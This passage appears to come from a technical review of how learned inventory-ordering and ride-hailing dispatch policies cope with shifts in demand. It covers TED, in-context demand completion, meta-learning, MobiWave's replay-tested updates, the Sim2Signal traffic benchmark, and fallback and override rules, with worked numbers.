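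Training on a wider range helps, but it takes longer and can worsen performance in some cases. A second network, trained on mean demand up to 25 and penalties up to 200, took 24 hours to train instead of 16. On products with a seven-period cycle, it beat the capped rule by 1.9%, compared with 4.4% for the original network. When orders could overtake each other, it did 1.5% worse than the rule, while the original network had done 1.3% better. The researchers expect more computing power to reduce these losses.

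Long delays cause a more basic problem because the network has inputs only for deliveries up to ten periods away. If a supplier's lead time grows from eight periods to twelve, the network cannot validly choose an order.

None of the tests changed demand during a run. TED's network can respond to a new estimate at once, but the estimates adapt slowly because both of TED's estimators give old and new data the same weight. Suppose a shop has observed 100 weeks with a mean demand of 100 units, and demand then jumps to 150. After ten more weeks, even with no stockouts, the estimated mean is only 104.5. Similarly, if 50 deliveries took two weeks and the next five take four, the estimated chance of a four-week delivery is only 9%. A shop could use only recent data, but this would make the estimates noisier. Temizöz and colleagues suggest other estimators for demand that changes over time.

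### Learning from the sales history in context

Another approach gives the sales history directly to a network. *In-Context Learning for Data-Driven Censored Inventory Control* (Mukherjee, Pham and colleagues, 2026) trains a generative model on many simulated products and then freezes its weights. For a new product, the model receives the orders, sales and stockouts so far. It fills in the missing demand with plausible values, including future demand, and the shop orders the b/(b+h) quantile of the completed series. "In-context" means that the model adapts only through the growing history in its input.

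Suppose the shop sold out at 100 units, and the model's distribution for that week's demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. Demand was at least 100, so the program draws a random number between 0.5 and 1 and reads off that percentile. A draw of 0.9 gives 125.6 units. Because the draws vary, some orders are larger than the best guess, which lets the shop observe demand it would otherwise have missed. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which picks each action according to the probability that it is best. In practice, the researchers draw several completed series and use the median order, which is more stable but probably explores less.

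Mukherjee and colleagues tested a change in demand family by training the model on exponential, lognormal, Gompertz and log-logistic demand and then using it on Weibull demand for 60 periods. When the best order was the 90th or 98th percentile of demand, the model did nearly as well as Thompson sampling that knew the correct family, and much better than Thompson sampling based on the training families. When the best order was the median, stockouts were frequent and the model lost more at the start, but its losses did not keep growing as those of Thompson sampling with the wrong family did.

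The shift to the new family was smaller than it sounds, because the exponential distribution is a special case of the Weibull. A second test was harder in one respect, since it used Weibull demand with parameters well outside the training range. The model again adapted much better than Thompson sampling with the outdated assumptions. On a real retail dataset, its gains were clearest when stockouts were frequent.

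The method's theory assumes that the shop orders the maximum possible quantity with at least some fixed probability in every period. If that probability is 5%, the relevant bound grows by a factor of 20. The tested algorithm orders the maximum only in an initial phase of about three periods, so it doesn't clearly satisfy the assumption. The experiments also had no lead time. Demand in the retail dataset could vary over time, but the researchers compared results by how often stockouts hid demand, not by how much demand had changed. The simulated tests kept the demand distribution fixed. These tests show that a frozen network can learn an unfamiliar kind of demand from scratch, which is easier than detecting a change in familiar demand.

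### Meta-learning and live updates in fleets

Fleet operators were using live updates before this work. DiDi's table of location values is one example. The standard update for such a table is

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

The bracket is the difference between what the car earned, including the value of its new location, and the old estimate. The step size α sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the estimate. Suppose a concert raises the value of a location from $10 to $20 and α is 0.1. The estimate is about $15 after seven trips and $19 after 22. A district with 100 trips an hour reaches $19 in 13 minutes, while one with a single trip an hour takes nearly a day. After the concert, the estimate takes as many trips to come back down, and there may be far fewer of them.

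Meta-learning aims to reduce the number of trips or episodes that a policy needs in order to adapt. In 2022, *Graph Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Transferable Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand* trained one network on several cities so that it would need only a little experience in a new one. The network carries a memory from step to step, so it can adjust without changing its weights. Tresca and colleagues later tested a sudden shift in New York demand, and a policy trained to adapt across cities closed about three-quarters of the gap between a policy trained only on Brooklyn and an optimiser. Part of that gain may come simply from training on more varied demand.

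### Updating a fleet from a short recent window

*MobiWave* changes the network's weights during operation, but adds several safeguards. The method works as follows:

1. It compares recent fleet data with older data from similar times, zones and levels of demand, giving more weight to differences that affect dispatch.
2. If the resulting drift score passes an upper threshold, updating begins. It stops only when the score falls below a lower threshold, so that small fluctuations don't switch it on and off.
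3. It selects the layers of the network that appear most affected, within a fixed budget, and freezes the others.
4. It trains these layers on the earlier part of the recent window.
5. It replays the later part with both the old and the updated policy, using the same cars and requests. It keeps the update only if the reward rises by a set margin and no monitored measure of service or safety gets too much worse. Otherwise it restores the old weights.

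In one setting, an update changed about 62,000 parameters, compared with 136,000 for full retraining. The tests used a simulated 20 × 20 grid with 60 cars. The table shows the share of time that active cars spent without passengers.

| Conditions | Frozen policy | Adaptive policy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 32.33% | 29.19% | 3.14 |
| Sudden local shock | 31.30% | 28.66% | 2.64 |
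| Gradual shift in commuting | 31.27% | 28.45% | 2.82 |
| Changed roads or travel times | 30.31% | 27.35% | 2.96 |
| Recurring event | 32.44% | 29.55% | 2.89 |
| Fewer cars | 30.85% | 28.02% | 2.83 |

The adaptive policy does better in every row, but its advantage is largest when nothing changes. The frozen policy also has a lower empty share under four of the five changes than with no change. So most of the benefit can't come from recovering from a shift. Extra training on the simulated city could explain it, since the policy may not have finished learning before the test.

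The safeguards had a small effect. Without the replay test, the average wait rose from 18.2 to 19.3 steps, and profit rose by 0.9%. The empty share rose by about half a point, less than the variation between runs. The replay test seems to protect riders more than revenue.

An update based on a temporary shock can also pass the test. If a concert lasts three hours and the recent window covers two, the earlier and later parts of the window can both contain concert traffic. An update that suits the concert would then pass, even though it will be wrong once that traffic ends.

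To limit this problem, *MobiWave* combines a fast memory of recent training steps with a slow one, whose weight is

ω = ω_max × P / (P + Δ)

Here P is a running average of the drift score and Δ is the score's latest rise. (The paper adds a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) If the score jumps from 0 to 1 and P moves a tenth of the way, then P is 0.1, Δ is 1 and the slow memory gets only 9% of its full weight. But if the score then stays at 1, Δ falls to zero at the next step and the slow memory gets its full weight. A shock can therefore count as lasting as soon as it stops getting worse. The method also writes to the slow memory less often when P is low, which gives some further protection.

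### Estimating the gap or ignoring it

No study compares all these methods with robust training on inventory or ride-hailing. The nearest broad comparison is *Sim2Signal*, in which Al Rafi and colleagues tested 18 methods on traffic signals. They created 33 differences between the training simulator and a second simulator that stood in for reality. Methods that estimated what had changed generally did better than those that made the policy insensitive to it.

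The clearest case was delay. In training, a signal changed as soon as the policy chose to change it, while in the second simulator it changed 20 to 60 seconds later. Two methods that predicted the traffic at the moment of the change removed most of the loss, even though they always assumed a delay of 20 seconds. A policy that trained with the delay but made no prediction recovered much less. For noisy or missing sensor data, reconstructing the true reading gave the lowest typical loss, ahead of methods that learned to ignore the noise.

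The pattern had exceptions. When vehicles behaved differently from those in training, estimating the new driving parameters did no better than randomized training, which used a random range of them. Randomized training also needed no data from the second simulator, while estimation used 100 episodes from it. When the second simulator prohibited some signal changes, the best method was randomized training with a filter that replaced prohibited actions with permitted ones. When sensors failed, even the best method often did worse than no correction.

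The overall result may not carry over to stock and fleets. Both simulators had the same traffic demand, so the benchmark did not test a demand shift. The differences between the simulators also stayed fixed while the methods adapted. For each kind of gap, the researchers applied only the methods built for it, whereas a retailer whose profit falls doesn't know whether the cause lies with customers, suppliers or its own records. Data are also scarcer. Up to 100 episodes at an intersection are easy to simulate, but a shop with a two-week lead time sees only about 26 complete order cycles a year if it waits for one delivery before placing the next order.

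The exceptions also matter more for inventory control and ride-hailing fleets than the main result does. Of these gaps, a change in how vehicles behave is the most similar to a change in a city's travel times, and estimation and random training performed equally well on it.

### Overrides and fallback rules

An operator can limit the damage from a bad estimate by switching to a simpler rule. The results for TED suggest switching to a capped base-stock rule when estimated demand rises above about 15. When demand was stable and inside the training range, the network saved less than 1% compared with the capped rule, but at a mean demand of 20 it cost 6.9% more. A shop that switched would therefore give up almost nothing. It would still have to calculate a new target and cap for the higher demand, and it would switch late if its estimate lagged behind actual demand.

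*MobiWave* falls back on the last accepted policy whenever an update fails its test. This is a sensible response to a bad update or a temporary shock. After a lasting change, however, the old policy may be causing the losses, and rejecting every update keeps it in place.

Evidence on human override is mixed. Alibaba's human buyers over-ordered during the pandemic, which suggests that letting worried buyers increase a policy's orders by hand is risky, at least for slow-moving goods. During the San Francisco power cut, however, Waymo suspended its service and recalled its cars, which ended a situation the cars could not resolve by themselves.

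Fallback rules can also fail if many vehicles need them at once. This happened to Waymo's requests for remote confirmation during the power cut and, if the 凤凰网 commentary is right about the cause, to the rule that stopped Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan. Stopping may be safe for one car on a quiet street, but not for a hundred cars in traffic on the same evening. An operator should test a fallback rule on the whole fleet at once, not only on single cars.
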